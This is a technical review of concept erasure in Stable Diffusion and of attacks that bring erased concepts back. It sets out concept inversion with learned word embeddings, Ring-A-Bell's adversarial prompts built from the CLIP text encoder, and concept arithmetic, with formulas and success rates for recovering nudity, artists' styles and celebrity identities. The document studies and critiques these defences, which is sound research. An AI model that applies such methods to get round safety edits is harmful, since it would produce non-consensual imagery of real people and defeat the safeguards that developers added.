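# How the component chosen for concept erasure affects resistance to adversarial prompts in diffusion models

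## The parts of a text-to-image model and what erasing a concept changes

A text-to-image diffusion model turns a written prompt into a picture. It starts from random noise and removes some of it at each of several dozen steps until an image is left. Stable Diffusion, an openly released family of these models, was trained on images scraped from the web and learned to produce nudity, the styles of living painters and near-copies of particular photographs. Concept erasure means changing the trained model so that it stops producing one chosen concept.

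Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, point out that anyone with the published code can switch off the safety filter that came with the first version of Stable Diffusion. Version 2.0 was retrained on filtered images, which took 150,000 GPU-hours, but it still produced 417 images with exposed body parts on a set of 4,703 test prompts, compared with 796 for version 1.4. Their own method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), edits the weights of the trained model. They claimed that the result "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights".

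Within months, other researchers had brought erased concepts back using either adversarial prompts (prompts that a search algorithm finds for this purpose) or newly learned word vectors. How often these attacks succeed seems to depend on which part of the model the erasure method changed.

### One prompt through Stable Diffusion 1.4

A tokenizer first splits a prompt, such as "a painting of olive trees in the style of Van Gogh", into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A lookup table then maps each token to its word embedding, a vector of 768 numbers. At this stage, a token has the same vector in every prompt.

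The word embeddings then enter the text encoder. In Stable Diffusion 1.x this is the text half of CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. The encoder's layers mix the vectors, so the output for "Gogh" also reflects the "Van" before it. The encoder outputs one vector per token, written $c_i$ below. It usually stays frozen while the image model trains (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2025, in the survey *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations*).

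The vectors $c_i$ guide the denoiser, a U-Net. At each step $t$, the U-Net receives the current noisy latent, a compressed version of the image, and predicts the noise in it. *Multi-Concept Customization of Text-to-Image Diffusion* (2022) divides the U-Net's weights into cross-attention layers, self-attention layers (in which regions of the image exchange information), and the remainder, mostly convolutions and normalisation. The prompt's vectors affect the image only through cross-attention.

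A cross-attention layer holds two matrices, $W_k$ and $W_v$, which turn each prompt vector into a key and a value:

$$k_i = W_k c_i, \qquad v_i = W_v c_i$$

Each region of the image supplies a query $q$. The layer compares the query with all the keys, converts the matches into weights that sum to one, and returns the weighted sum of the values. Roughly, the keys determine where in the image a word matters, and the values determine what it contributes there. After the last denoising step, a separate decoder turns the latent into pixels.

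One more operation matters for erasure. At every step the denoiser runs twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and the sampler combines the two predictions. This is classifier-free guidance:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon(x_t, \varnothing) + \alpha\,[\epsilon(x_t, c) - \epsilon(x_t, \varnothing)], \qquad \alpha > 1$$

The bracketed term is the difference the prompt makes, and it gives a direction towards the concept. When $\alpha$ is above one, the sampler overshoots in that direction, so the image follows the prompt more closely.

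### The ESD objective

ESD uses the same bracket with its sign reversed. Gandikota and colleagues start from a distribution they would like the edited model to have: the original probability of an image, divided by the probability that the image shows the concept, raised to a power $\eta$. Bayes' rule and the standard link between probabilities and noise predictions turn this wish into a target for the denoiser, and the training loss is the squared distance from the target:

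$$\ell_{\text{ESD}} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c) - \big(\epsilon_{0}(x_t, \varnothing) - \eta\,[\epsilon_{0}(x_t, c) - \epsilon_{0}(x_t, \varnothing)]\big)\big\|^2$$

Here $\epsilon_\theta$ is the model being trained and $\epsilon_0$ is a frozen copy of the original. The first term, $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c)$, is the trained model's prediction when the prompt names the concept. The target is the original model's prediction with an empty prompt, $\epsilon_0(x_t,\varnothing)$, minus $\eta$ times the concept direction. With $\eta = 0$, the trained model would treat the concept's name like an empty prompt, and larger values steer it away from the concept.

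The method needs no training images, because the model being trained generates partly denoised latents from the concept's name and the frozen copy supplies the two predictions for the target. When the concept was nudity, training with $\eta = 1$ removed 83% of the nude images and lowered classification accuracy on pictures of unrelated objects by 7%. Training with $\eta = 10$ removed 92% but lowered accuracy by 34%.

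The loss leaves open which weights should move to satisfy it, and on this point the ESD paper splits the method in two. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u trains the denoiser's other layers. The reasoning came from looking at what the layers do. In two similar pictures of a car, one from a prompt with the word "car" and one without it, self-attention contributed car features both times, while the contribution of cross-attention depended on the word. So the team proposed ESD-x for named artistic styles, where the edit should act only when someone asks for the artist, and ESD-u for nudity and whole classes of objects, which should disappear whatever the wording. (In the later paper on UCE, described below, a sentence has ESD-u training only the cross-attention layers; the original definition is the one that other work follows.)

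The paper's results support this for ordinary prompts. The 4,703 test prompts, from the I2P collection, often lead to inappropriate images without explicitly asking for them. On the sexual category, the average probability of unsafe content was 0.35 for the unedited model, 0.23 after ESD-x and 0.12 after ESD-u, both at $\eta = 3$. The preferred version of ESD-u, with $\eta = 1$, reduced the number of images with exposed body parts from 796 to 134.

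The training loss also matters, not only the choice of layers. *Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion* (2024) trains only the cross-attention layers but replaces ESD's loss with its own self-distillation method, SDD. SDD reduced nudity significantly more than ESD-x did, and the paper concludes that removing nudity does not require training the other layers. Two erasers that change the same component can therefore behave quite differently, which makes comparisons between components harder to interpret.

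### Which part each eraser changes

UCE, short for Unified Concept Editing, also works on cross-attention but involves no training. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, solve a least-squares problem for new matrices $W_k$ and $W_v$. The new matrix should send the erased concept's vector $c$ to a chosen output $v^*$, and should go on treating a list of preserved concepts $c_j$ as before:

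$$\min_W \; \|Wc - v^*\|^2 + \sum_j \|Wc_j - W_{\text{old}}c_j\|^2$$

When erasing an artist's style, $v^*$ is the old output for a neutral word such as "art". When erasing nudity, it is the old output for an empty prompt. The problem has an exact solution, and the edit takes less than a minute. UCE needs only linear cross-attention projections, so *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) includes it as a baseline that carries over to other architectures.

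Ablating Concepts (abbreviated AC or CA) overwrites the target with a broader "anchor" by training the model to predict for "Van Gogh painting" what it predicts for "painting". Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* and tried the same loss on the cross-attention keys and values, on the word embedding alone and on the full U-Net. Training the cross-attention keys and values worked well for styles and characters. For memorised images, training the full U-Net worked best and reduced the average share of near-copies from 60.1% to 0.3%.

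The loss in *Forget-Me-Not* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) penalises attention from image regions to the concept's tokens in every cross-attention layer. Training only those layers and training the whole U-Net could both remove the concept. But when the whole U-Net was trained, it tended to take fewer steps for the model to lose its general ability to draw, and in some cases the model collapsed before the forgetting was complete.

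Some erasers change weights elsewhere, as AdvUnlearn does in the text encoder. In *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) combined the ESD loss with adversarial training, which generates attacks while the eraser trains, and found that this worked better on the text encoder than on the U-Net. They also found that one encoder trained this way can be used with several image models. For the remaining methods, the table follows Kim and Qi's survey (2025), *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, except for the location of SPM's adapter, which comes from *Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning* (2024).

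| Eraser | Component it changes | How the choice varies, or how the method works |
|---|---|---|
| ESD-x | Cross-attention layers | Proposed for named styles |
| ESD-u | All denoiser layers except cross-attention | Proposed for nudity and objects |
| UCE | Cross-attention key and value matrices | Same matrices for every concept; the target output differs |
| Ablating Concepts (AC, CA) | Cross-attention keys and values | Full U-Net for memorised images; a variant changes only the word embedding |
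| Forget-Me-Not | Cross-attention layers or the whole U-Net | Loss acts on the cross-attention maps in both cases |
| SPM | One-dimensional adapter on the U-Net's attention modules | The adapter transfers between models |
| Selective Amnesia | Denoiser | Continual learning: forgets one concept while a penalty protects the rest |
| SalUn | Denoiser weights with the most influence on the concept | Gradients pick out the weights |
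| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | Denoiser stays as it was |

EraseDiff and ScissorHands, two further methods that appear in comparisons of erasers, also change the denoiser.

The method name in a results table does not always show which weights were changed. *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) attacked a ready-made ESD-x model for nudity, although the original ESD paper had proposed ESD-u for that concept. In October 2026, the experiments in *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) still used ESD-x under the name "ESD", with 200 training steps per erasure instead of the 1,000 in the original ESD paper. Poor results for "ESD" may therefore be weak evidence about ESD-u.

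### Where an attacker can enter

Someone can also feed their own signal into the model at different points along the prompt's path, and the entry point determines which parts of the model the signal then passes through.

| Entry point | What the attacker controls | What the signal still passes through |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete tokens | The wording of the prompt | Embedding table, text encoder, cross-attention, rest of the denoiser |
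| Word embeddings | A vector that need not belong to any word | Text encoder, cross-attention, rest of the denoiser |
| Encoder output | The vectors $c_i$ themselves | Cross-attention, rest of the denoiser |
| Noisy image | The latent at the start or partway through | The denoiser; any prompt enters separately |

The attacker's access limits which parts of the model they can attack. With black-box access, as on a commercial website, a person can only submit inputs and look at the images. Those inputs are usually limited to text tokens, though some services also accept a starting image. With white-box access, the attacker has the weights, can compute gradients through the network and can insert vectors anywhere in it. Anyone can download Stable Diffusion, so white-box attacks on it are realistic. Kumari and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that a user with the weights could teach the model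 the concept again, and that even a user without them might be able to search step by step for a prompt that works.

An edit to one component can fail to stop a concept that enters the model elsewhere, most clearly when it enters after the edited component. Erasing a concept from the text encoder has no effect on an attacker who supplies the encoder's output directly, and an attacker with white-box access can also restore the original encoder. Erasing it only from cross-attention leaves self-attention and convolutions unchanged, and an attacker who starts from a latent that already carries traces of the concept relies on those layers. This text-free recovery includes the case in which the original model does the first part of the denoising and the erased model finishes.

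The other case is less obvious. A signal may pass straight through the edited component and still escape, because the edit covers only some of the inputs that the component can receive. UCE shows this exactly. Subtract the old matrix from the solution of the least-squares problem, for one erased concept $c$, and the change in the layer's output for any input $c'$ comes to

$$(W - W_{\text{old}})\,c' = (v^* - W_{\text{old}}c)\,\big(c^{\top} M^{-1} c'\big), \qquad M = cc^{\top} + \sum_j c_j c_j^{\top}$$

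The last bracket is a single number that measures how far $c'$ overlaps with the erased concept's vector, after an adjustment for the preserved concepts. If it is zero, the edited layer returns the same keys and values as before the edit. An attacker therefore needs a vector for which this number is small and from which the rest of the network still draws the concept. The algebra does not guarantee that such a vector exists, and only experiments can show whether one does. ESD-x has no such formula, but its loss involves only prompts that name the concept, so the model's response to other vectors depends on how far the training generalises.

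Erasure generalises to some extent across different wordings of a concept. Gandikota and colleagues applied ESD-x to five paraphrases of "Eiffel Tower" and then asked for the tower by name. The unedited model drew it in 79 of 100 images, and the edited ones drew it in 38 on average. Kumari and colleagues found that generalisation depended on which component they edited. When they changed only the word embedding, a slight misspelling brought an erased character back, because a misspelt name uses other tokens and so other embeddings. The version that changed cross-attention withstood the same misspellings, but after the removal of Van Gogh's style it could still paint *The Starry Night* when the prompt gave the picture's title.

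These results suggest that an eraser protects only against attacks through entry points whose signals must pass through the weights it changed, and only for inputs close to those it was trained on. The attacks in the following sections test this hypothesis. According to Xie and colleagues, most erasers rely on the assumption that a concept occupies a partly separate region of the model's internal representations, so a local edit can remove it. Sharma, Sarkar and colleagues (2024) argue in *Unlearning or Concealment* that existing methods mostly break the link between the concept and its usual prompts and leave the concept in the model.

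Differences in robustness may have causes other than the choice of component. SDD's result shows that the loss can matter as much as the layers. A model may also resist attack only because it has become worse at drawing anything, so attack studies report image quality alongside attack success rates.

### How the experiments keep score

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test prompts for which a classifier finds the erased concept in the generated image. A lower ASR means the model is more robust. In the AdvUnlearn paper, the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 scores 100% on the nudity test, so an edited model's score on that test can be read as the share of the original behaviour that survives or returns. The classifier's mistakes affect the ASR. Gandikota and colleagues checked images by hand and found that NudeNet, the usual nudity detector, raises false alarms more often for one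 of its categories than for the others.

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures how much a set of generated images differs from a set of real ones, so lower is better. An image-recognition network extracts features from each image, and FID compares the mean and spread of those features between the two sets. The CLIP score measures how well an image matches its prompt, using the similarity of their CLIP embeddings, and higher is better. Researchers usually compute both using captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs.

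In UCE's own tests, erasing 100 artists raised FID from the original model's 14.49 to 15.09 and lowered the CLIP score from 31.32 to 30.08. Erasing 500 raised FID to 72.40 and lowered the CLIP score to 21.06, meaning that the images were poor and largely stopped following the prompt.

Both measures can miss damage to concepts close to the erased one. Erasing nudity with ESD-u improved FID from 14.50 to 13.68, and the ESD paper suggests this is because COCO contains no nudity. In the paper's experiments on erasing single object classes, a classifier's average accuracy on the nine classes meant to be kept fell from 78.2% to 63.2%.

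FID and CLIP scores also can't be compared directly between papers. The unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 has an FID of 14.50 in the ESD paper and 16.7 in the AdvUnlearn paper. The original model's CLIP score is 0.1592 in the ESD paper and 31.32 in the UCE paper, and the two still differ after multiplying the first by 100. An eraser's FID or CLIP score is meaningful only when compared with the unedited model's score from the same experiment.

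## Concept inversion with a learned word embedding

An attacker who has the model's weights can compute a new word embedding instead of searching through existing words. Textual Inversion, a technique for personalising image generators, does this from a few example images. Given photographs of someone's dog, it finds a vector for a made-up word that makes the model draw that dog, without changing the model itself. *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* applies the technique to erased models and calls the attack concept inversion. Other papers also call it CCE, after the first three words of the title.

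### How the attack works

The attacker adds a placeholder word to the vocabulary and looks for the embedding $v$ that solves

$$v_* = \arg\min_v \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,\epsilon,\,t}\; \big\|\,\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c(v))\,\big\|^2$$

Here $x$ is an example image of the erased concept, and $x_t$ is its latent after the attacker has added noise $\epsilon$ for step $t$. The erased denoiser is $\epsilon_\theta$, and $c(v)$ is the text encoder's output for a prompt that contains the placeholder. This is the standard loss for training diffusion models, which measures the error in the predicted noise. Unlike ordinary training, concept inversion keeps the weights fixed and passes the gradient back through the denoiser and the text encoder to update only the 768 numbers in $v$.

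The formula doesn't include the concept's name, so only the example images specify the concept. If some $v$ helps the denoiser predict the noise in pictures of parachutes, a prompt containing that $v$ will also steer new images towards parachutes.

Under the threat model, the attacker has the erased model's weights, knowledge of the erasure method, moderate computing power and some example images, which an image search can supply. The attacker may not change the weights, since retraining the model on the concept would trivially bypass the erasure. The paper concedes that this scenario is of limited practical use, but keeping the weights fixed makes the experiment informative, because whatever the model draws must come from the erased network and one short learned vector.

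### Results on objects

The team attacked seven erasure methods. Five change the denoiser's weights. The other two, Negative Prompt and Safe Latent Diffusion, leave the weights unchanged and steer sampling away from the concept.

The main numerical test used Imagenette, a set of ten easily recognised object classes such as church, parachute and golf ball. The team erased each class, generated 500 images, and counted how often a ResNet-50 image classifier ranked the erased class first. Unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 averaged 77.9%.

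| Eraser | Layers changed for objects | Accuracy after erasure | Accuracy after inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | Denoiser except cross-attention | 0.2% | 60.1% |
| UCE | Cross-attention keys and values | 2.9% | 59.4% |
| Ablating Concepts | Cross-attention keys and values | 0.04% | 45.5% |
| Forget-Me-Not | Denoiser except cross-attention | 3.9% | 44.6% |
| Selective Amnesia | Denoiser except cross-attention | 10.6% | 40.3% |

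For Ablating Concepts the team ran the released training script, and the table gives the layers that this method usually changes.

The variant of ESD depended on the concept. For styles, the team attacked the ESD-x models that ESD's developers had released, and for objects it trained its own ESD-u models. The 2023 preprint of *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* names ESD-x for nudity. Its main text also names ESD-x for identities, but its appendix gives ESD-u. The 2024 published version names ESD-u for both nudity and identities. That fits the ESD paper's advice, so the preprint's ESD-x label for nudity was probably a mistake.

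Negative Prompt and Safe Latent Diffusion leave the original network's weights unchanged, so they serve as a rough reference point. Plain Textual Inversion failed against them, so the team changed the objective to make the learned word cancel the steering and reproduce the prediction that the concept's name would normally give. Accuracy rose from 28.6% to 76.2% for Negative Prompt and from 23.0% to 79.5% for the medium setting of Safe Latent Diffusion, recovering roughly all of the original accuracy in both cases.

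The five methods that change weights end up 18 to 38 points below the original, so the paper's claim that all seven can be "fully circumvented" is too strong for these five. The edit may have removed part of the concept, the edited model may generate worse images in general, or the search may have missed a better vector. The averages are not enough to tell which of these explanations apply.

They also obscure large differences between objects. After inversion, the classifier recognised parachutes in over 92% of images from four of the five edited models. It recognised golf balls in 96.2% of the original model's images, but after inversion in only 18.6% of images from UCE and 28.6% from ESD-u.

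### Results on styles, people and nudity

For artistic styles, fifty participants saw five real works by an artist beside another image and rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that it had the same style. Across the seven methods, images from the erased models averaged 1.31 and images made with the learned word averaged 3.7. Images made with the learned words also scored higher than the unedited model's images of the same styles.

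To test identity erasure, the team erased Brad Pitt and Angelina Jolie and measured how often a celebrity detector recognised them in generated images. The rate was 90.9% for the original model. Among the erased models, concept inversion raised it from 1.9% to 76.6% for Ablating Concepts, from 4.8% to 67.1% for Selective Amnesia, from 0% to 62.3% for UCE, from 0.4% to 60.7% for ESD-u and from 0.3% to 47.0% for Forget-Me-Not.

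For nudity, the example images were 382 pictures generated by Stable Diffusion 1.4 in which NudeNet had found exposed body parts. The team put the learned word in front of all 4,703 I2P prompts and counted the body parts that NudeNet detected. The unedited model's count was 99.75, apparently an average over eight categories of body part. The erased models' counts averaged 26.21 across the seven methods without the learned word and 170.93 with it. The count with the learned word probably exceeds the unedited model's because the word pushes every prompt towards nudity, including the many that did not lead there before.

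Selective Amnesia was the exception. Its count rose only from 2.5 to 5, while the count for Ablating Concepts rose from 12.5 to 252.63. According to the paper, the Selective Amnesia model had also become worse at unrelated concepts.

### Do erasers act as input filters?

The team concluded from these results that erasers perform a kind of input filtering. An erased model suppresses the concept for the prompts used in erasure and similar ones, but can still draw it for other inputs. The eraser lowers the probability of generating an image of the concept given certain inputs, but leaves the overall probability of generating one largely unchanged.

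Embeddings learned on an erased model also produce the concept in the original model. This is evidence that inversion finds a mapping from embedding to concept that existed before erasure and that erasure did not remove. If the embeddings relied on changes introduced by erasure, they would not be expected to work on the original model.

Transfer in the reverse direction, from the original model to the erased ones, is much weaker. In *M-ErasureBench*, Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) erased the ten CIFAR-10 object classes and used an object detector to measure the share of images in which the erased class still appeared. With a plain prompt, that share was 26.5% for ESD, 18.5% for UCE and 15.0% for Receler, an eraser that uses adversarial training. Embeddings learned on each erased model raised the shares to 91.1%, 90.4% and 56.0%. Embeddings learned on the original model and inserted into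 the erased ones gave only 41.2%, 35.7% and 12.4%.

A filter would produce this asymmetry. A vector learned on the original model may well land in the blocked region near the concept's name, whereas a vector learned on the erased model has to lie outside it. The asymmetry could also arise because attacks generally work best on the model they were optimised against. But when Weng and colleagues added slight noise to the example images before learning embeddings on the original model, the share rose to 74.0% for ESD and 54.2% for UCE. They attribute the rise to the noise making the embeddings drift in meaning, which would help if it moved them out of the blocked region.

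A year later, the New York group tested the filter idea more directly in *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors* (Pham, Marshall and colleagues, 2024). They ran Textual Inversion but required the learned embedding to lie within a set range of similarity to the embedding of "Van Gogh". On the original model, embeddings at many distances from the name produced the style. ESD blocked the style for embeddings close to the name, but the erased model still produced it for those further away.

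Pham and colleagues then built a model small enough to search almost exhaustively, a generator of handwritten digits whose "prompt" was a vector of only eight numbers. They trained one version to draw other digits when the prompt asked for a zero, which is how most erasers work. For another version, they trained a copy to draw zeros whatever the prompt, then subtracted the resulting change in weights, called a task vector, from the original weights. They tried every prompt on a grid with up to five or six values per number, or about 1.7 million prompts at six values. The first version still had prompts that produced a zero with very high probability. The task-vector version lowered that probability at every grid resolution they checked.

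In Stable Diffusion, the task vector also withstood concept inversion, but only when applied strongly, and a strong edit can harm the generation of unrelated concepts. The toy model is therefore better evidence for why erasure methods are vulnerable than for the task vector as a solution.

Independent work reaches a similar picture without learning any embedding. Petsiuk and Saenko (2024), in *Concept Arithmetics for Circumventing Concept Inhibition in Diffusion Models*, write the erased model's guidance towards a concept $c$ as a mixture:

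$$g(c) = \lambda(c)\,y_0 + \big(1-\lambda(c)\big)\,g^*(c), \qquad \lambda(c) = e^{-|c - c_t|/\sigma^2}$$

Here $g^*$ is the original guidance, $y_0$ is the eraser's replacement output, and $c_t$ is the erased concept. The weight $\lambda$ equals one at the erased concept and decreases with distance from it, at a rate set by $\sigma$. If guidance for combined concepts is roughly additive, an attacker can take the guidance for a phrase that joins the erased concept to an unrelated one and subtract the guidance for the unrelated concept alone. The result approaches $g^*(c_t)$ as the unrelated concept moves further from the erased one.

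Petsiuk and Saenko report that such combinations significantly increased how often erased concepts returned. The exponential form is an assumption, and UCE's exact solution has a different form, but in both the edit weakens as the input moves away from the erased concept.

The filter reading also explains why, in the table of objects, inversion recovered about as much from ESD-u as from UCE, even though ESD-u was designed to work however the prompt is worded. Both variants of ESD train only on prompts that name the concept, so the filtering probably comes more from the inputs used in erasure than from the layers edited.

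### Whether the embedding reveals the concept or teaches it

Textual Inversion was designed to make a model generate things absent from its training data, such as a particular dog. A successful inversion on an erased model could therefore mean either that the concept survived erasure or that the example images reintroduced it.

The New York team ran two controls to test whether inversion depends on what a model saw in training. In the first, they applied Textual Inversion to film characters and searched LAION-5B, a web dataset, to check what Stable Diffusion could have seen. The search found many duplicate images of Sonic and Miles Morales, but few or none of Gwen Stacy and Spiderman 2099. The film that introduced Spiderman 2099 came out after the dataset. In the second, they trained two small diffusion models on handwritten digits, one on all ten digits and one without the zero, and tried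 to invert a zero in both. In both experiments, inversion worked significantly worse for concepts the model had rarely or never seen.

So learning an embedding of 768 numbers does not generally add a missing concept to a network. The controls don't measure how much an embedding can add, though, because the paper shows only sample images and gives no recovery rate to compare with the 40% to 60% for erased objects. Results described as "worse" could still include some successes. A model that generates handwritten digits also has few features it could combine into a missing digit. Stable Diffusion can draw white spheres, dimpled surfaces and grass, and an embedding that produces all three may satisfy a golf ball classifier even if the model no longer has a concept of a golf ball. A better baseline would be a model of the same size trained without the concept and attacked with the same images.

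Other results are mixed on whether the learned embedding teaches the model a concept or recovers one that remains after erasure. The style ratings suggest some teaching, because the learned words were trained on real paintings and came closer to the real artists than the original model did. In Weng and colleagues' benchmark, each embedding was learned from a single reference image, so it could store details of that picture along with the class. By contrast, Petsiuk and Saenko's concept arithmetic uses no example images and learns nothing, so any concept it recovers must already be in the model. The nudity embeddings were learned from images that the original model had generated, so they did not come from outside material.

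*SuMa* (2025) reports that repeated rounds of Textual Inversion on Stable Diffusion 1.4 found multiple vectors for the same concept. The first four rounds gave informative vectors for every concept, but by the fifth the identities seemed to be exhausted. An erasure method that blocks the region around a concept's name may therefore leave several vectors that can still generate the concept.

On balance, inversion is good evidence that an erased model can still draw the concept from some input. It is weaker evidence that the model still stores the concept as a unit, and the recovery rate does not measure how much of the concept remains. Inverting an image into starting noise raises the same problem. *TINA+* (2026) warns that a standard inversion proves little if even a random diffusion model yields something that looks like the concept. Still, *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion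 Unlearning* (2026) calls learned embeddings a critical vulnerability of current methods.

### What the ranking says about components

The choice of layers does not determine robustness in the object results. ESD-u and UCE change entirely different parts of the denoiser but differ by 0.7 points, whereas ESD-u and Selective Amnesia change the same part and differ by 20 points.

The ranking also changes with the type of concept. Ablating Concepts came third on objects but was the easiest of the five to reverse on identities, while Selective Amnesia went from least recovered on objects to second most recovered on identities. For styles, the team used versions of ESD, UCE, Selective Amnesia and Forget-Me-Not that all edit cross-attention, so the style results allow almost no comparison between components.

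Forget-Me-Not's place in the ranking depends on three badly damaged models. Inversion recovered at most 0.2% for chain saws, churches and English springers, and the paper reports that the models with these objects erased also drew unrelated things poorly. Forget-Me-Not has the fourth-highest average recovery across all ten objects, but the highest across the other seven, at 63.7%, compared with 57.3% for ESD-u, 56.9% for UCE and about 47% for Ablating Concepts and Selective Amnesia. The 63.7% is not a fair score either, because it leaves out the objects on which inversion failed.

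The methods differed in how much they erased before the attack. Selective Amnesia still drew recognisable churches in 56.2% of images at that stage, so some of its 40.3% was never erased. Success on plain prompts did not predict resistance. The classifier found almost nothing after either Ablating Concepts or ESD-u, but the two differed by 15 points after inversion. Settings also varied. Forget-Me-Not came with no training details, so the New York team tuned it until the erasure looked effective, and a different stopping point might have given a different result.

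The experiment shows that a learned embedding can still recover a concept whether the erasure method edited cross-attention or the rest of the denoiser. None of the seven methods changed the text encoder, so the ranking provides no evidence about that component. Isolating the effect of the edited layers would require applying the same loss to different parts of the model, bringing each version to the same accuracy on plain prompts, and checking that image quality is similar. ESD-x and ESD-u are close to such a pair, but the New York team attacked ESD-x only on styles and ESD-u only on objects, people and nudity.

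## Ring-A-Bell's prompts built from the text encoder alone

Concept inversion needs the erased model's weights and a vector that corresponds to no word, but most people who use an image generator can only type prompts. *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable Are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?* (Hsu, Tsai and colleagues, 2023) presents an attack that finds adversarial prompts using only a CLIP text encoder. It never queries the erased model, so an attacker can prepare the prompts once and try them on any generator.

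### How the attack works

The first step isolates the concept. The team had ChatGPT write pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, for example a landscape description with and without the words "with Van Gogh style". The attack encodes both prompts of each pair, subtracts one result from the other, and averages the differences over all $N$ pairs:

$$\hat c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[f(P_i^{c}) - f(P_i^{\bar c})\big]$$

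Here $f$ is the text encoder, $P_i^{c}$ is the prompt with the concept and $P_i^{\bar c}$ is the prompt without it. Averaging over the pairs removes most of what is specific to any one pair and leaves a direction in the encoder's output space.

The second step adds this direction to the encoding of an ordinary prompt $P$, with a strength $\beta$:

$$z = f(P) + \beta\,\hat c$$

The result $z$ represents the original prompt with a large dose of the concept. Usually no real prompt has exactly this encoding, so the third step looks for the sequence of $K$ tokens that comes closest:

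$$\hat P = \arg\min_{P' \in S^K} \big\|f(P') - z\big\|^2$$

$S$ is the encoder's vocabulary. Tokens can't change by small amounts, so Ring-A-Bell uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate prompts and repeatedly recombines and mutates them. The resulting prompts read like strings of word fragments.

None of the three formulas contains the denoiser, so the attack cannot search for gaps in a particular eraser. It relies on the erased model still associating the concept with some encodings other than those of its usual names.

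### Results on erased models

The team ran the attack on 95 nudity prompts and 250 violence prompts from the I2P collection and generated one image per prompt. They used NudeNet to check for exposed body parts and Q16, a classifier that flags inappropriate images in general, to check for violence. In the "union" version of the attack, they made three adversarial prompts from each original, with different lengths or strengths, and counted a success if any of them worked.

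The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for the models with changed weights, and for two methods that only steer sampling.

| Model | Nudity: original prompts | Nudity: attack | Nudity: union | Violence: original prompts | Violence: attack | Violence: union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited Stable Diffusion | 52.63% | 93.68% | 97.89% | 60.4% | 96.4% | 99.6% |
| ESD | 12.63% | 35.79% | 55.79% | 42.4% | 54.0% | 86.0% |
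| Ablating Concepts | 58.95% | 89.47% | 96.84% | 62.0% | 97.6% | 100% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 37.89% | 68.42% | 94.74% | 50.4% | 79.6% | 98.8% |
| Negative Prompt | 4.21% | 34.74% | 49.47% | 28.0% | 80.0% | 94.8% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strongest setting | 2.11% | 42.11% | 57.89% | 16.0% | 19.2% | 40.4% |

The attack raised every score, including the unedited model's, which rose from 52.63% to 93.68% on nudity. Much of the increase therefore comes from prompts that express the concept more strongly. A fairer measure is the share of the unedited model's unsafe images that an eraser prevents. ESD's share fell from 76% on the original prompts to 62% under attack for nudity, but rose from 30% to 44% for violence. Forget-Me-Not prevented about 27% of the nude images in both conditions, so its score rose from 37.89% to 68.42%, roughly in proportion to the unedited model's.

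Hsu and colleagues write that neither Ablating Concepts nor Forget-Me-Not could effectively remove nudity or violence, and that they included both for completeness. On the original nudity prompts, the Ablating Concepts model produced more nude images than the unedited one. Its 89.47% rate under attack therefore reflects a failed erasure and is almost no evidence of whether adversarial prompts can bring back an erased concept.

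The union scores also need careful interpretation, because each original prompt gets three attempts. If each attempt succeeded independently at ESD's 54% rate on violence, at least one would succeed for about 90% of prompts, close to the 86% the team measured.

ESD's nudity score of 35.79% comes from 95 prompts with one image each, so chance alone makes it uncertain by roughly ten points either way. The score also depends on the search. Changing only the prompt length moved it between 14.74% and 35.79%, and a different search algorithm gave 11.58%. The same change of algorithm raised Negative Prompt's score from 34.74% to 56.84%, which reversed the order of the two methods.

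Comparing Ring-A-Bell with QF-Attack, an earlier method that also uses only CLIP's text encoder, gives some idea of what the concept direction adds. Against ESD, QF-Attack reached 6.32% on nudity, below the original prompts, and 56% on violence, slightly above Ring-A-Bell's single setting.

### ESD used different layers for nudity and violence

The ESD row seems to compare components. Hsu and colleagues describe the training in one sentence, which lists two concepts, two sets of layers and two guidance strengths, matched by the word "respectively". The sentence reads most naturally as saying that the nudity model is ESD-u with $\eta = 1$ and the violence model is ESD-x with $\eta = 3$. On that reading, the attack success rate was 35.79% for ESD-u and 54% for ESD-x, which might suggest that changing the cross-attention layers gives weaker protection.

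The two numbers come from experiments that differ in too many other ways to support this. The concept, guidance strength, test prompts, attack settings and classifier all changed along with the layers. ESD-x also started from a much higher score than ESD-u, 42.4% against 12.63%, so the attack added fewer points to it. Violence is a broader target than nudity, and the team described it to ESD with a list of words that included harassment, humiliation and blood. The concept can make a large difference even when a method changes no layers. Under attack, Negative Prompt did far worse on violence than on nudity, while the strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion did far better on violence.

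Using ESD-x for violence also goes against the advice of Gandikota and colleagues, since violence, like nudity, can appear in an image without being named in the prompt.

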